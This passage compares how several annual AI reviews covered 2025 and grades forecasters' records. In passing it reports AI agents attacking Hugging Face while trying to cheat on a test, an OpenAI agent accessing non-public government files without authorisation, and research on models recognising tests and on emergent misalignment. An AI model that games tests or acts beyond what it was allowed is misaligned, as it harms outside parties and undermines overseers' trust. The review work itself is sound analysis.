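| Criterion | Grok images | Hugging Face attack | Anthropic's statement | Riemann proof | Cheaper inference |
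|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danger threshold | Low | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| AI doing AI research | Low | Low | High | Medium | Medium |
| Acting against instructions | Low | High | Low | Low | Low |
| Loss of measurement | Low | High | Medium | Low | Low |
| Changed expectations | Low | High | Low | High | Low |
| Adoption and institutions | High | Medium | Low | Low | High |
| Present harm | High | Medium | Low | Low | Low |

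Every criterion that ranks either the Grok images or Anthropic's statement high ranks the other low. Grok mostly produced what its users asked for, so the images are a case of misuse, which the Shallow Review team excludes from its definition of safety. But the harm reached many people through a widely used product, and institutions had to respond. Malaysia and Indonesia temporarily banned the chatbot, and the EU opened an investigation into X. Anthropic's statement harmed nobody, but if the company's expectation is right, it concerns how quickly every other danger could arrive.

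The statement gets a low rating for changed expectations because it was largely expected by then. Anthropic had warned in an earlier version of the prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and METR had published its findings five days before. A reviewer who treats METR's report and the statement as one development would give a higher rating.

The attack on Hugging Face is the only development with at least a medium rating on six of the seven criteria. It wasn't itself a threshold crossing, but Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reports that safety experts saw it as a sign that OpenAI's models had reached the company's "critical" level for cybersecurity. OpenAI later placed GPT-6 Astra at that level. The attack also led two members of Congress to introduce a bill that would require developers to keep the ability to shut their systems down. Its immediate damage was probably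 limited, since the agents were only trying to cheat on a test.

The Riemann proof is a great achievement, but its importance for risk is indirect. None of the danger thresholds described above concerns pure mathematics, and people could still check the result. The organisations behind the proof-checking language Lean and its library of mathematics expressed "full confidence" in the proof a day after the announcement. The proof mainly shows that AI can help with research at the highest level when a program can verify the answer. AI research often lacks such a check, so the proof is only partial evidence that AI could take it over. The proof will also surprise some readers less than others, since by October Benaich was already reporting nine solutions to problems in Epoch AI's collection of open mathematical problems, four of them found by AI alone.

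Cheaper inference is easy to overlook because it happens gradually. None of Euronews's 13 moments is about it, and Benaich discusses it as a business matter. Yet it could push a model past a danger threshold even if the model's abilities don't improve. Suppose a model could replace all of Anthropic's researchers but cost 50 times as much as they do. At the current rate, its cost would fall tenfold, to the company's limit of five times the researchers' cost, in about 11 months. This assumes that the trend on five benchmarks also applies to research, which is uncertain. Lower costs also remove one obstacle to adoption, though they don't change the rules and habits that Narayanan and Kapoor emphasise.

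Adding up the ratings would not produce a fair overall ranking. The criteria overlap, so a threshold for automated research counts the same concern twice. A reviewer who cares mainly about loss of control also has no reason to give present harm equal weight.

### What a reviewer has to state

Two careful reviewers could still fill in the table differently. For their ratings to match, they would first have to agree on an outcome and a time period, since they would rank the same events differently for "loss of control within ten years" than for "serious harm from AI". They would also have to distinguish an event from reports of it. For example, a reviewer could list Anthropic's statement, the acceleration behind it, or METR's measurement of that acceleration.

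Reviewers also need to agree on what counts as evidence, since one might accept a company's expectation while another might require an observation that outsiders can check. If they judge an event by how it changed expectations, they would have to name the people whose views count and use predictions made before the event. To rank events, they also need a scale, such as each reviewer's estimate of how much an event changed the probability of the chosen outcome. Their estimates may still differ, but readers could then see whether they disagree about the facts or about the risk.

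Even when the facts of an incident are clear, it can be hard to decide which review period it belongs to. Euronews reports that an OpenAI agent accessed non-public files on an Australian government website on 18 June 2026, that OpenAI informed the government on 10 September, and that the prime minister made it public on 23 September. A review with a cut-off date of 31 August would include the incident if it went by the date of the action, but not if it went by the date of disclosure.

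A usable rule for incidents might therefore be to include any action by an AI system that neither its developer nor its user had authorised, that affected people or computers outside the developer, and that the developer or an independent investigator publicly confirmed before the cut-off date. By that rule, a review of 2026 would include the attack on Hugging Face. It would exclude the outage inside OpenAI on 4 July, which affected only the company's own systems, and the Grok images, which users asked for. Without the condition about users, two reviewers could again disagree about Grok, because they would have to decide whether its developer had authorised such images.

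## The same year in different reviews

Five reviews of 2025 came out within about six months of one another and treated the same events very differently. Nathan Benaich's State of AI Report appeared in October 2025, the Shallow Review and Gavin Leech's companion essay in December, the International AI Safety Report in February 2026 and the AI Index in April. The fifth, *2025* (Willison, 2025), is an essay posted on 31 December by Simon Willison, a software developer who has reviewed each year in language models since 2023.

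The table compares how the reviews covered ten developments. "Main" means the development is in the review's summary or key points, or has its own heading. "Mention" means it appears only elsewhere in the review. The State of AI Report has two summaries, a launch essay from Air Street Press (2025) and an overview by Benaich (2025), in *State of AI Report 2025*. Three of the publications are far longer than their summaries, so the full text may still cover a development marked "not in summary".

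| Development of 2025 | State of AI Report | Shallow Review and Leech | International Report | AI Index | Willison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model | Main | Mention | Mention | Main | Main |
| Gold-level results at the mathematical olympiad | Main | Mention | Main | Main | Main |
| Data-centre growth | Main | Nothing | Main | Main | Main |
| Longer time horizons | Not in summary | Main | Main | Not in summary | Main |
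| Release of Claude Code, a coding agent | Not in summary | Mention | Mention | Not in summary | Main |
| First safeguards switched on for biological risk | Not in summary | Mention | Main | Not in summary | Nothing |
| METR's trial of AI-assisted programmers | Not in summary | Mention | Mention | Not in summary | Nothing |
| California's frontier AI law | Not in summary | Mention | Mention | Not in summary | Nothing |
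| Models recognising tests | Not in summary | Main | Main | Not in summary | Nothing |
| Emergent misalignment | Not in summary | Main | Not in summary | Not in summary | Nothing |

No development is a main finding in all five reviews, and only R1 and the olympiad results appear in all of them. The summaries of the State of AI Report and the AI Index match on every row, although different people wrote them six months apart. Both are general reviews that put models, money and computing power first. The match depends partly on which developments are listed, since four of the ten concern safety or its regulation. If the list included more business news, the Shallow Review would have the most gaps.

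### Different lessons from the same events

Four of the five reviewers gave data centres a prominent place, but each covered a different aspect. Air Street Press highlighted Stargate, a planned American project that would cost $500 billion and draw 10 gigawatts of power. Stanford HAI counted 5,427 existing data centres in the United States, more than ten times as many as in any other country. It put existing capacity for AI at 29.6 gigawatts, so Stargate alone would equal about a third of that. Bengio and colleagues concluded that a shortage of energy would probably not stop growth before 2030. Willison wrote mainly about public opinion, which he saw turning sharply against new data centres. In December, more than 200 environmental groups had demanded a halt to building them in the United States.

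Reviewers also interpreted the olympiad results differently. Models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems. Willison was impressed because the organisers write new problems every year, so the answers couldn't have been in the training data. Stanford HAI contrasted the gold medal with the finding that the best model read analogue clocks correctly only 50.1% of the time. Leech thought success in competition mathematics meant less than people had expected, because new problems turned out to have a lot in common with old ones. The use of new problems rules out memorised answers but not Leech's objection, since a model could solve an unseen problem by combining familiar techniques.

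Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all took extra precautions against biological misuse during 2025. Bengio and colleagues report that Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter rules than any of its earlier models, because it couldn't rule out that further tests would show a dangerous level of capability. They also cite a study in which AI helped people with harmless stand-ins for weapons work substantially more than internet access alone did, whereas earlier studies had found little or no effect. Leech gives the subject one line, noting that companies began in May to say that their models had dangerous capabilities, which he counts among his reasons for thinking that capability had grown quickly. He also quotes another writer's observation that Anthropic and Google DeepMind had loosened some safeguards that they considered excessive.

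The reviewers disagree more seriously about whether AI made people more productive. Bengio and colleagues call the evidence inconclusive. They cite studies in which developers with AI assistants finished certain tasks 20% to 30% faster, and METR's trial, in which experienced programmers worked 19% slower with AI. Leech points out that most of these programmers had less than 50 hours of practice with AI tools. Stanford HAI reports that AI raised productivity by 14% to 26% among software developers and customer-support staff, but helped less, or slowed people down, when the work required more judgement.

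Benaich relied on a survey of about 1,200 people who work with AI, 92% of whom said it had made them more productive. He cautions that the respondents were engaged users and that the survey was not a controlled experiment. METR's trial, which his summary does not mention, gives a stronger reason for doubt, because its participants also thought AI was helping them.

### How far behind were Chinese models?

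In October 2025, Air Street Press called China "a credible and popular #2" in AI. The following April, Stanford HAI wrote that the performance gap between American and Chinese models had "effectively closed". Between these two dates, the Shallow Review team wrote that there were "some informal reasons to doubt" the capabilities of Chinese companies, and Leech stated that these companies were not at the frontier, despite appearances. The reviewers used different evidence:

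| Reviewer | What they compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Air Street Press | Models' reasoning and coding ability | Chinese models within a few points of OpenAI's |
| Air Street Press | New fine-tunes on Hugging Face | 40% built on Qwen, Alibaba's family of models |
| Stanford HAI | The top American and top Chinese model, March 2026 | American model ahead by 2.7% |
| Bengio and colleagues | The best open-weight and best closed models on the Epoch index | Open-weight models up to about a year behind |
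| Willison | Open-weight models on Artificial Analysis's index, December 2025 | The top five all Chinese |
| Shallow Review team | No systematic measurement | Doubts about capability |

A fine-tune is a version of a model that someone has trained further for a particular purpose. Counting fine-tunes on Hugging Face shows which models people like to adapt, but only among open-weight models, since people can't download the others. Qwen's 40% share therefore supports the word "popular" in Air Street's verdict, but it doesn't show how close Qwen was to the leading American models, most of which are closed.

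Stanford HAI's figure of 2.7% probably compares ratings on Arena, the voting site. If the leader had a rating of about 1,500, the gap was about 40 points, and voters would have preferred the American model about 56 times in 100. The percentage means little because the scale's zero point is arbitrary. If Arena's operators added 1,000 points to every rating, the gap would shrink to 1.6% without changing the expected result of any comparison.

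The gap is more useful when expressed in time. The top Arena rating rose by about 180 points in roughly three years, or 60 a year, so 40 points represent about eight months of progress. Bengio and colleagues similarly put the best open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones. Their comparison is only a rough guide to China's position, since some open-weight models are American. But on the ranking Willison used, the best American one, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, was sixth with 61 points, against 68 for Z.ai's GLM-4.7. "Effectively closed" and "about a year behind" may therefore describe much the same gap.

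The reviews still contradict each other on whether Chinese models had already taken the lead. Stanford HAI writes that American and Chinese models had traded the lead several times since early 2025. Yet in October 2025, Benaich predicted that a Chinese lab would overtake the American ones on a major leaderboard, such as Arena, within 12 months. If a Chinese model had already led Arena, he would have been predicting something that had already happened. The two may have used different rankings, or Stanford HAI may have counted ties, since the only example in its summary is R1, which "briefly matched" the top American model in February 2025.

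The Shallow Review team's doubts can't be tested in the same way, because the team gave no figures. It noted that Chinese companies were often severely short of computing power, which is a reason to expect weaker models but doesn't measure how capable they were. Leech's reason for distrust was more general. He thought most benchmarks were poor at predicting even how models should rank, so near-equal scores didn't prove near-equal ability. That warning is fair, but it doesn't show that Chinese scores were more inflated, because American companies also train their models to do well on tests. One reader of the Shallow Review replied that a new DeepSeek model had apparently reached gold-medal level at the olympiad.

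At the end of 2025, Chinese companies probably led in open-weight models and trailed the best American models by less than a year on public tests. They may have lagged further in ordinary use, but none of the five reviewers measured this.

### Scope, dates, evidence and readers

Scope explains many of the gaps in the table. The Shallow Review team excludes misuse and policy, so biological safeguards and California's law appear only in Leech's essay, and only briefly. Scope doesn't explain why Stanford HAI left the law out of its main findings, since the AI Index has a chapter on policy. The Index's co-chairs wrote instead that the United States had "shifted toward deregulation" in 2025. That may describe federal policy well, but California's law added regulation by requiring developers to be open about their safety frameworks and to report serious incidents.

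Cut-off dates explain few of the omissions. California passed its law in September, and R1, Claude Code, the olympiad and the first biological safeguards all came earlier, so Benaich could have included any of them in his October summary.

Dates matter more for the figures. Bengio and colleagues, who used evidence published before December 2025, wrote that the most capable systems had a 50% success rate on software tasks that take people just over two hours. Willison, writing at the end of December, used a METR chart on which Claude Opus 4.5 reached nearly five hours. His figure was more than twice as high because his evidence was a month newer, even though he published five weeks before they did.

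Reviewers who ask the same question can also get different answers from different kinds of data. Stanford HAI reported that 88% of organisations had adopted AI, based on a survey in which companies described their own use. Air Street Press reported that 44% of American businesses were paying for AI, based on payments by customers of Ramp, which handles business spending. A firm whose staff use a free chatbot could count in the first figure but not the second, and Ramp's customers may not be typical of American businesses. Benaich's overview describes the increase in paid use more carefully than the launch essay, as growth within Ramp's customer base.

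The treatment of Claude Code shows most clearly how the intended reader affects a review. Willison considered its release in February the most impactful event of 2025. He writes for people who build software, and by December Anthropic said the product was bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year. Bengio and colleagues, writing for policymakers, list it in a table as one example of an AI agent. Policymakers have less reason to care about a particular product than about what such agents can do, so both choices make sense. By contrast, emergent misalignment gave safety researchers a new subject, and the Shallow Review lists 17 works on it, but it was of little immediate use to the developers who read Willison.

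### Funding and conflicts of interest

All five reviews have some connection to organisations with a stake in the subject.

- **State of AI Report:** Air Street Capital, Benaich's venture capital firm, is named as a co-author. It invests in companies that the report discusses, and gains if they do well.
- **Shallow Review:** Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, paid for the work. It also funds AI safety research, the subject of the review.
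- **International AI Safety Report:** The British government holds the copyright, and British and Indian ministers wrote forewords, but governments have no veto over the content.
- **AI Index:** The Index has its own funders. Its data partners include McKinsey, which advises companies on using AI, and GitHub and LinkedIn, which belong to Microsoft. The steering committee includes Jack Clark of Anthropic and James Manyika of Google.
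- **Willison's essay:** Willison pays for Claude himself but had a free allowance from Anthropic for previewing a model. He also appeared in an OpenAI launch video and sells a monthly newsletter. He mentions all of this in the essay.

These interests don't explain the differences in the table very well. Air Street Press called the panic over DeepSeek's low training costs overblown, which suits an investor in AI companies. But it also described safety budgets as "anemic", estimating that 11 leading American safety organisations would together spend $133 million in 2025, less than the frontier companies spent in a day. An investor has no obvious reason to draw attention to that. Stanford HAI named Anthropic's model as the leader while an Anthropic co-founder sat on its steering committee, but if the ranking came from Arena, outside voters decided it.

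A conflict of interest is more likely to affect what reviewers leave out than to make them report false figures, and omissions are harder to detect. For example, an investor and a neutral reviewer might both report growing revenue accurately, but the investor might give less space to a trial in which AI slowed programmers down. Nothing in Benaich's summary shows that this happened. His broad subject and short essay are enough to explain the omission.

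The reviews also share contributors, so they are less independent than their separate publishers suggest. Nestor Maslej is an author of the AI Index and a core writer of the International AI Safety Report. Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI contributed to the AI Index, informally reviewed the International AI Safety Report and commented on the Shallow Review. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, reviewed the State of AI Report and commented on the Shallow Review.

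The reviews also share data. Leech and Bengio's team both use Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, and Stanford HAI takes its count of notable models from Epoch AI. An error in Epoch AI's data could therefore appear in several reviews and look like agreement. Agreement is more reassuring when reviews use different sources for the same fact, as when Willison uses a ranking from Artificial Analysis and the International AI Safety Report uses a chart from Epoch AI.

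### The delay between event and publication

Reviewers can shorten the wait between their cut-off date and publication, but a yearly schedule causes a delay of its own. If events are spread evenly over the period, then:

average delay = time from cut-off to publication + half the period covered

The AI Index came out on 13 April 2026, on average about nine and a half months after the events of 2025. Benaich publishes almost immediately after his cut-off, but readers still wait an average of six months for his account of an event. The wait for a single event depends mostly on when it falls in the cycle. DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, and Benaich covered it less than nine months later, before any of the other four. Google released Gemini 3 Pro slightly too late for that edition and almost eleven months before his next one. Willison wrote about Gemini 3 within about six weeks of its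 release.

Waiting can improve a reviewer's judgement. A week after R1's release, the chip-maker Nvidia lost about $593 billion in market value as investors worried that developers would need fewer chips. A reviewer writing that week might have described a turning point for the industry. By October, Air Street Press could explain that cheaper training had led companies to train more and buy more chips, and Willison noted in December that Nvidia's share price had passed its earlier level. Waiting does not help with fast-moving measurements such as time horizons, because the figures are older when they appear.

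When a reader offered to help with future editions of the Shallow Review, a team member replied that they were thinking of making it "real-time rather than annual" and would discuss it once they had recovered from the latest one. The reading would be manageable, since the team's raw collection of just over 2,000 links works out to about 40 a week, of which about 13 would make the final list.

Sorting papers as they come out would be harder than sorting them once a year, when the team can see most of the year's papers before choosing headings. Emergent misalignment, for example, was a new agenda in 2025, and nobody could have known from the first paper that a line of research would follow. A team sorting continuously would have had to file that paper under an older heading, then move it when others appeared.

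Continuous updating would also make it harder to find out what the authors believed earlier. Benaich's overview of the 2025 edition, by contrast, keeps that year's findings and predictions as "what we knew then". The Shallow Review team could keep a similar record by saving a dated copy of its list every few months, including the headings and staff estimates. Bengio's team already partly does this by publishing two dated updates between its full reports.

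## Checking reviews against what happened next

A reviewer who describes a year after it has ended can usually find an explanation that fits what happened, while a forecaster has to commit to one beforehand. In October 2024, Benaich predicted that investment in humanoid robots would trail off because their makers were struggling to find a market. Investment rose from $1.4 billion to $3 billion. He may have been right that the makers were struggling, but he was wrong about how investors would respond. He could have described the struggle alone with little risk, but a summary of 2024 like that would not have exposed his mistake about investors.

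Among the main annual reviewers, only Benaich regularly publishes forecasts and grades them a year later. For the other reviews, the nearest substitute is to check the accuracy of forecasts that informed people in general made for the same year.

### The State of AI Report's scorecard

Each edition of the State of AI Report ends with about ten predictions for the next twelve months. According to the report's audit page (2026), every prediction should have a named event, a threshold and a deadline. A year later, the authors grade it as a hit, a partial or a miss and give a one-line reason. A partial is a forecast that got the direction right but failed a specific condition, for example because the event was smaller than predicted or a different company was responsible. The authors promise never to edit the original wording or quietly change a grade.

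| Edition | Hits | Partials | Misses | Graded | Strict hit rate | Rate with half credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 8 | 38% | 44% |
| 2019 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 67% | 75% |
| 2020 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 8 | 63% | 69% |
| 2021 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 8 | 50% | 50% |
| 2022 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 9 | 56% | 61% |
| 2023 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 10 | 50% | 60% |
| 2024 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 10 | 50% | 60% |
| 2025 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 10 | 20% | 45% |
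| Total | 33 | 13 | 23 | 69 | 48% | 57% |

The authors give two overall rates:

strict hit rate = 33 ÷ 69 = 48%

rate with half credit for partials = (33 + 6.5) ÷ 69 = 57%

The forecasts from 2025 produced the fewest hits of any edition and by far the most partials. If each had the same 53% chance of a hit as the earlier ones, the chance of two or fewer hits out of ten would be only about 4%. The events may have been harder to predict, but the authors also seem to have become stricter. In 2022, they counted a forecast that a new kind of game-playing agent would surpass people as a hit because two projects had made "progress in this direction". In 2026, three groups had reported meaningful scientific discoveries by AI, but the authors gave that forecast only a partial because experts didn't broadly agree that the discoveries were significant.

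The October publication date also meant that the authors graded one forecast before its outcome was known. The forecast was that opposition to data centres would sway some of the 2026 American elections, and they graded it "partial" a month before the vote.

Through the 2024 edition, Benaich did best on industry, with 75% on ten forecasts, and worst on geopolitics and investment, with 38% on four forecasts each. He scored 63% on research and 44% on hardware. Adding the 2025 forecasts lowers industry to 68% and raises geopolitics to 43%. With so few forecasts, the scores also depend on how each one is classified. The prediction about investment in humanoids counts under industry, and moving it to investment would have lowered the investment score from 38% to 30%.

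The authors blame timing for most of their misses. In 2018 they predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies would become an explicit part of the trade war between America and China. They graded this a miss in 2019, but by 2022 chips were central to American export controls. A 2023 forecast that someone would spend over $1 billion training a single model also came true, but after its deadline. The audit clearly identifies only these two misses as having come true later, so readers can't tell how many of the other 21 were merely early. The authors also admit to underestimating investors' enthusiasm, such as for humanoid robots, and to picking the right trend but the wrong company. For example, they expected Apple's research to drive the trend towards AI that runs on people's own devices. Apple shipped such features, but its research didn't drive the trend.

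### Checking the grades

Authors who grade their own predictions may be generous. The audit advises readers to treat partials "with appropriate suspicion", and some of the hits deserve it too. The scorecard, State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026), gives the reason for each grade, so readers can look for doubtful ones.

One forecast from 2021 was that small models would match the 90.88% accuracy of CoAtNet-7 on ImageNet, an image-recognition test, with a tenth as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Google's MaxViT reached 89.53% with about a fifth as many. MaxViT met neither condition, but the authors graded the forecast a hit. They gave the same grade to a forecast that an AI-generated song would enter the top ten of the Billboard Hot 100 or Spotify's top hits of 2024. They cited an earlier song that "already did this" and another that reached number 27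 in Germany.

A third doubtful hit is the prediction that a large AI company would acquire or build a company making chips for running models. According to a note on the scorecard, the 2024 edition had "broadened" the wording to "acquires or builds". That is hard to reconcile with the promise never to edit a forecast after publication.

The authors sometimes graded themselves strictly. They predicted that Nvidia would announce a strategic relationship with a company working on artificial general intelligence (AGI), and gave themselves only a partial because Nvidia had invested in several such companies. Regrading the three doubtful hits and the one about game-playing agents as partials would lower the strict rate from 48% to 42% and the other rate from 57% to 54%. Generous grading makes some difference, but not enough to decide whether the record is good.

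### Is 57% good?

A hit rate means little without a base rate, which is how often such events happen anyway. For example, someone who predicted every year that Nvidia would still exist would have a perfect record. The authors write that most of their forecasts concern unlikely events, so a 50% score shouldn't count as guessing. But in at least five of the 69 forecasts, they predicted that something would stay the same or not happen, including that Nvidia would not complete its purchase of Arm and that global AI governance would remain mostly voluntary. Four of those five forecasts were scored as correct and one as partly correct.

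On the public forecasting site Metaculus, 31 people answered the question *How many State of AI Report 2020 predictions will be judged true* (2020) before the report's authors graded their own forecasts. The median answer was about four of the eight forecasts that were later graded, and the authors judged five true. The authors did slightly better than outsiders expected, but outsiders hadn't regarded that year's forecasts as mostly unlikely. Nobody seems to have repeated this useful check for later editions.

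The largest gap in the record is that the forecasts have no probabilities. With probabilities, readers could calculate a Brier score, which penalises a forecaster for the distance between the stated probability and the outcome:

Brier score = average of (probability − outcome)²

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% gets 0.25.

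Suppose that two forecasters, Ana and Omar, publish the same ten predictions and six come true. On the State of AI scorecard they would both have a 60% hit rate. But Omar had given all ten a 90% chance. Ana had given five of them a 90% chance, and all five came true; she had given the other five a 30% chance, and one came true. Their scores are:

Omar = (6 × 0.1² + 4 × 0.9²) ÷ 10 = 0.33

Ana = (5 × 0.1² + 1 × 0.7² + 4 × 0.3²) ÷ 10 = 0.09

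Omar did worse than someone who said 50% every time, while Ana could tell likely events from unlikely ones. Readers of Benaich's predictions cannot know whether he forecasts more like Omar or more like Ana.

Even Brier scores are comparable only between people who answer the same questions, and luck strongly affects scores based on a few dozen outcomes. With 69 forecasts, the strict hit rate has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points.

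The nine open forecasts for 2027 have no probabilities either. Most are specific. One is that Visa or Mastercard will introduce a dispute rule assigning liability for purchases by AI agents, and another is that an AI-led cyberattack will steal the complete weights of a closed frontier model from a leading company. The last is only the words "AGI 2027", with no definition of AGI, so by the authors' own rules it shouldn't count as a checkable forecast.

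### The AI Digest survey

A survey of forecasts for 2025 avoided several of these problems. AI Digest, a website that tracks AI progress, asked everyone the same numerical questions around the end of 2024. Epoch AI analysed the answers of 421 people, most of whom had found the survey through AI Digest's newsletter or X posts. They were not a cross-section of experts, though about 73% had some professional or academic experience of AI, usually five years or less. Half of all respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction.

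| Question | Value when the survey opened | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55.0% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2.0% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

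RE-Bench has seven open-ended machine-learning problems, scored so that the code a model starts with gets 0 and an expert's solution gets 1. Cybench uses tasks from professional hacking competitions, and OSWorld has simple computer tasks such as adding page numbers to a document.

The median forecast for FrontierMath was almost exactly right, but partly by luck, because errors in opposite directions largely cancelled out. OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open, and the best reported score jumped from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast was about 30% below the final score among people who answered before the announcement, and about 10% above it among those who answered afterwards.

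Among the benchmarks, forecasters were furthest off on Cybench, a hacking test, where their predictions were too low. Some had not extrapolated the existing trend, and others thought companies would avoid reporting high scores because these would attract scrutiny. Forecasters were too optimistic about SWE-bench Verified, where companies had strong reasons to report progress.

Some of the outcomes are also less exact than they look. The RE-Bench result covers only five of the seven problems, and the maintainers of OSWorld changed most of its tasks in July 2025, between the forecast and the result.

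The survey also asked how likely OpenAI was to raise its official risk levels. The median chance was 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. It removed a fourth category, persuasion, so that question had no answer. The three median forecasts have a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than forecasting 50% each time, though three questions can't show much about the forecasters' skill. On weapons, many respondents correctly doubted that models would help experts invent new kinds of threat, but OpenAI's definition of high risk also included helping people with only basic training, which they had not expected models to do.

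Forecasters did worst on revenue. Part of the error came from the survey, which used OpenAI's August 2024 revenue of $4.7 billion as its starting figure. By the end of that year the total was about $6.4 billion. But correcting this would not have fully fixed the forecasts, because many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, and tripling $6.4 billion gives only $19.2 billion. In Metaculus' *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey*, a smaller group of eight people independently forecast too little as well, at $16.3 billion. Fifteen people in that survey forecast 65.7% on FrontierMath, far above the result.

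Even Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the AI Digest survey, expected only about $17 billion in revenue. She wrote on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that she had been too optimistic about most benchmarks and much too pessimistic about revenue, the reverse of the usual complaint about forecasters. Measured by revenue, customers' demand grew faster than even enthusiasts expected, which is also a difficulty for Leech's judgement that AI had become more impressive but not proportionally more useful.

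Respondents could add a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the true value. If they had judged their uncertainty well, about 80% of the ranges would have contained it. The actual share was 87% for SWE-bench Verified and 70% for Cybench, but under 58% for revenue. All the ranges for a question depend on a single outcome, so one surprising year can make a whole group look overconfident.

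The survey is less informative about the long run. Accurate one-year forecasts can't settle whether human-level AI will arrive by 2030, because two people can agree on next year's scores and disagree about how much those scores matter. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* suggests that, on a naive reading, the group's roughly correct benchmark forecasts mean the world is on track for the group's median date of 2030 for human-level AI. But people who expected it after 2030 did at least as well as those who expected it sooner.

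### Grading AI 2027

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has also graded its own work. In April 2025 it published AI 2027, a detailed scenario in which AI automates coding and then advances to superintelligence during 2027. The group included dates and numbers so that people could check its predictions. In February 2026, the group's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* concluded that measurable progress had been 58% to 66% as fast as in the scenario.

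On this measure, 100% means events kept exactly to the scenario's schedule. In the scenario, for example, the most valuable AI companies were worth $500 billion by June 2025, two months after publication. OpenAI, which was worth $300 billion at the start, reached that value around October. The rise took six months instead of two, which is about a third of the predicted pace.

The overall figure depends on how the authors combined the results. Averaging all 15 predictions gives a pace of 75%, and their median is 84%. But seven of the 15 concern computing power, so the authors averaged by category instead. Choosing this method after seeing the results is a weakness. However, it made their scenario look less accurate, so they probably didn't choose it to make themselves look good.

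Results varied widely by category. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, ahead of the predicted $18 billion. On SWE-bench Verified, the scenario predicted a score of 85% by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%. For the length of coding tasks that models can complete 80% of the time, progress was at 104% of the pace in the authors' corrected calculation, but only 66% of the pace in the graph they originally published, which contained an error. A strict grader would use the published graph, since that is what readers saw.

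The authors judged most of their descriptions of 2025 accurate, including unreliable personal assistants and increasingly independent coding agents. They had expected the leading company to be three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but found a lead of two months at most. They also counted some easy successes, such as their description of how developers train a model to follow a written specification, which they acknowledged was already true when they wrote it.

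By August 2026, the AI Futures Project had raised its estimate to 70–90% of the scenario's pace, with 75% as a working figure. The increase doesn't prove that progress sped up, because the project had also removed some predictions from the comparison. It dropped the old benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the one for SWE-bench Verified, where progress had been slow, and the computing predictions for late 2025.

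They found that the scenario's section on early 2026, "Coding Automation", had held up well, but the next section had not. In that section, the Chinese government merges the country's AI projects and prioritizes acquiring computing power, but they saw no sign of this. Their largest numerical error was on public concern about AI, which had not grown in the survey they had chosen. They now wonder whether it was the right survey. Like the AI Digest respondents, they had expected Americans to start naming AI as a top national problem much sooner than Americans did.

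### Leech's open questions

Leech ended his essay on 2025 with eight questions for the following year, seven of them linked to markets on Manifold, a site where people bet play money on future events. He asked whether:

- training models to reason mostly draws out abilities that they already gained in pretraining;
- reinforcement learning on tasks with automatic checks helps with tasks that have none;
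- the damage that too much of this training does to other skills is only a result of developers' inexperience;
- time horizons are really growing so fast, and as fast on messy tasks as on tidy ones;
- models are becoming more original, or only recombining close copies of test material in their training data;
- the part of a model that does general reasoning is quite small;
- developers can get very far simply by adding ever more subjects to training.

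The one question without a market was how much new knowledge requires experiments as well as thought.

These questions are deeper than most of Benaich's forecasts, which makes them harder to settle. Two people can accept every published result and still disagree about whether reasoning "mostly" draws out old abilities.

Researchers have produced the most evidence on time horizons, but it is mixed. In January 2026, Cotra forecast that the longest horizon METR reported by the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a 20% chance that it would be under 15 hours. METR put Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, at about 12 hours. Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) that her software forecasts already felt "much too conservative".

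But the measurements are rough. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that the test has only about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, and that the true horizon could often be half or twice the estimate. Fitting other reasonable curves to the data would lower recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35%, for example from 12 hours to just under eight. An error of a factor of two equals three to four months of progress at the recent rate.

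Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) estimates that horizons on easily checked software tasks are about 20 times as long as on METR's tasks. The author had expected a factor of four. This is good evidence that models can do much longer tasks when a program can check the result. It doesn't answer Leech's question about rates of improvement, because models could be far behind on messy tasks and still be improving on them just as fast.

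The evidence on research judgement, which Leech raised alongside originality, is also divided. In preliminary results from the AI Futures Project, Claude Opus 5 matched human experts at judging research ideas on tasks with checkable answers. The TASTE experiment had no checkable answers, so it compared models' judgements with experts' opinions. The best model agreed with the experts less often than another researcher probably would have.

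Some of these questions will soon have better data. AI Digest's second survey, which closed on 25 January 2026, covered benchmarks, revenue, public opinion and how much AI speeds up developers' work. *What will be the METR time horizon*, a market on Manifold, the site Leech used, copies one of the survey's questions. In March, traders gave a 70% chance that the doubling time would be under four and a half months. The answer depends on data up to 31 December 2026, so the organisers can't settle it until 2027. Cotra's forecasts also run to the end of December. She forecast $110 billion for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and this time she gave a range, with an 80% chance of more than $60 billion and a 20% chance of more than $300 billion.
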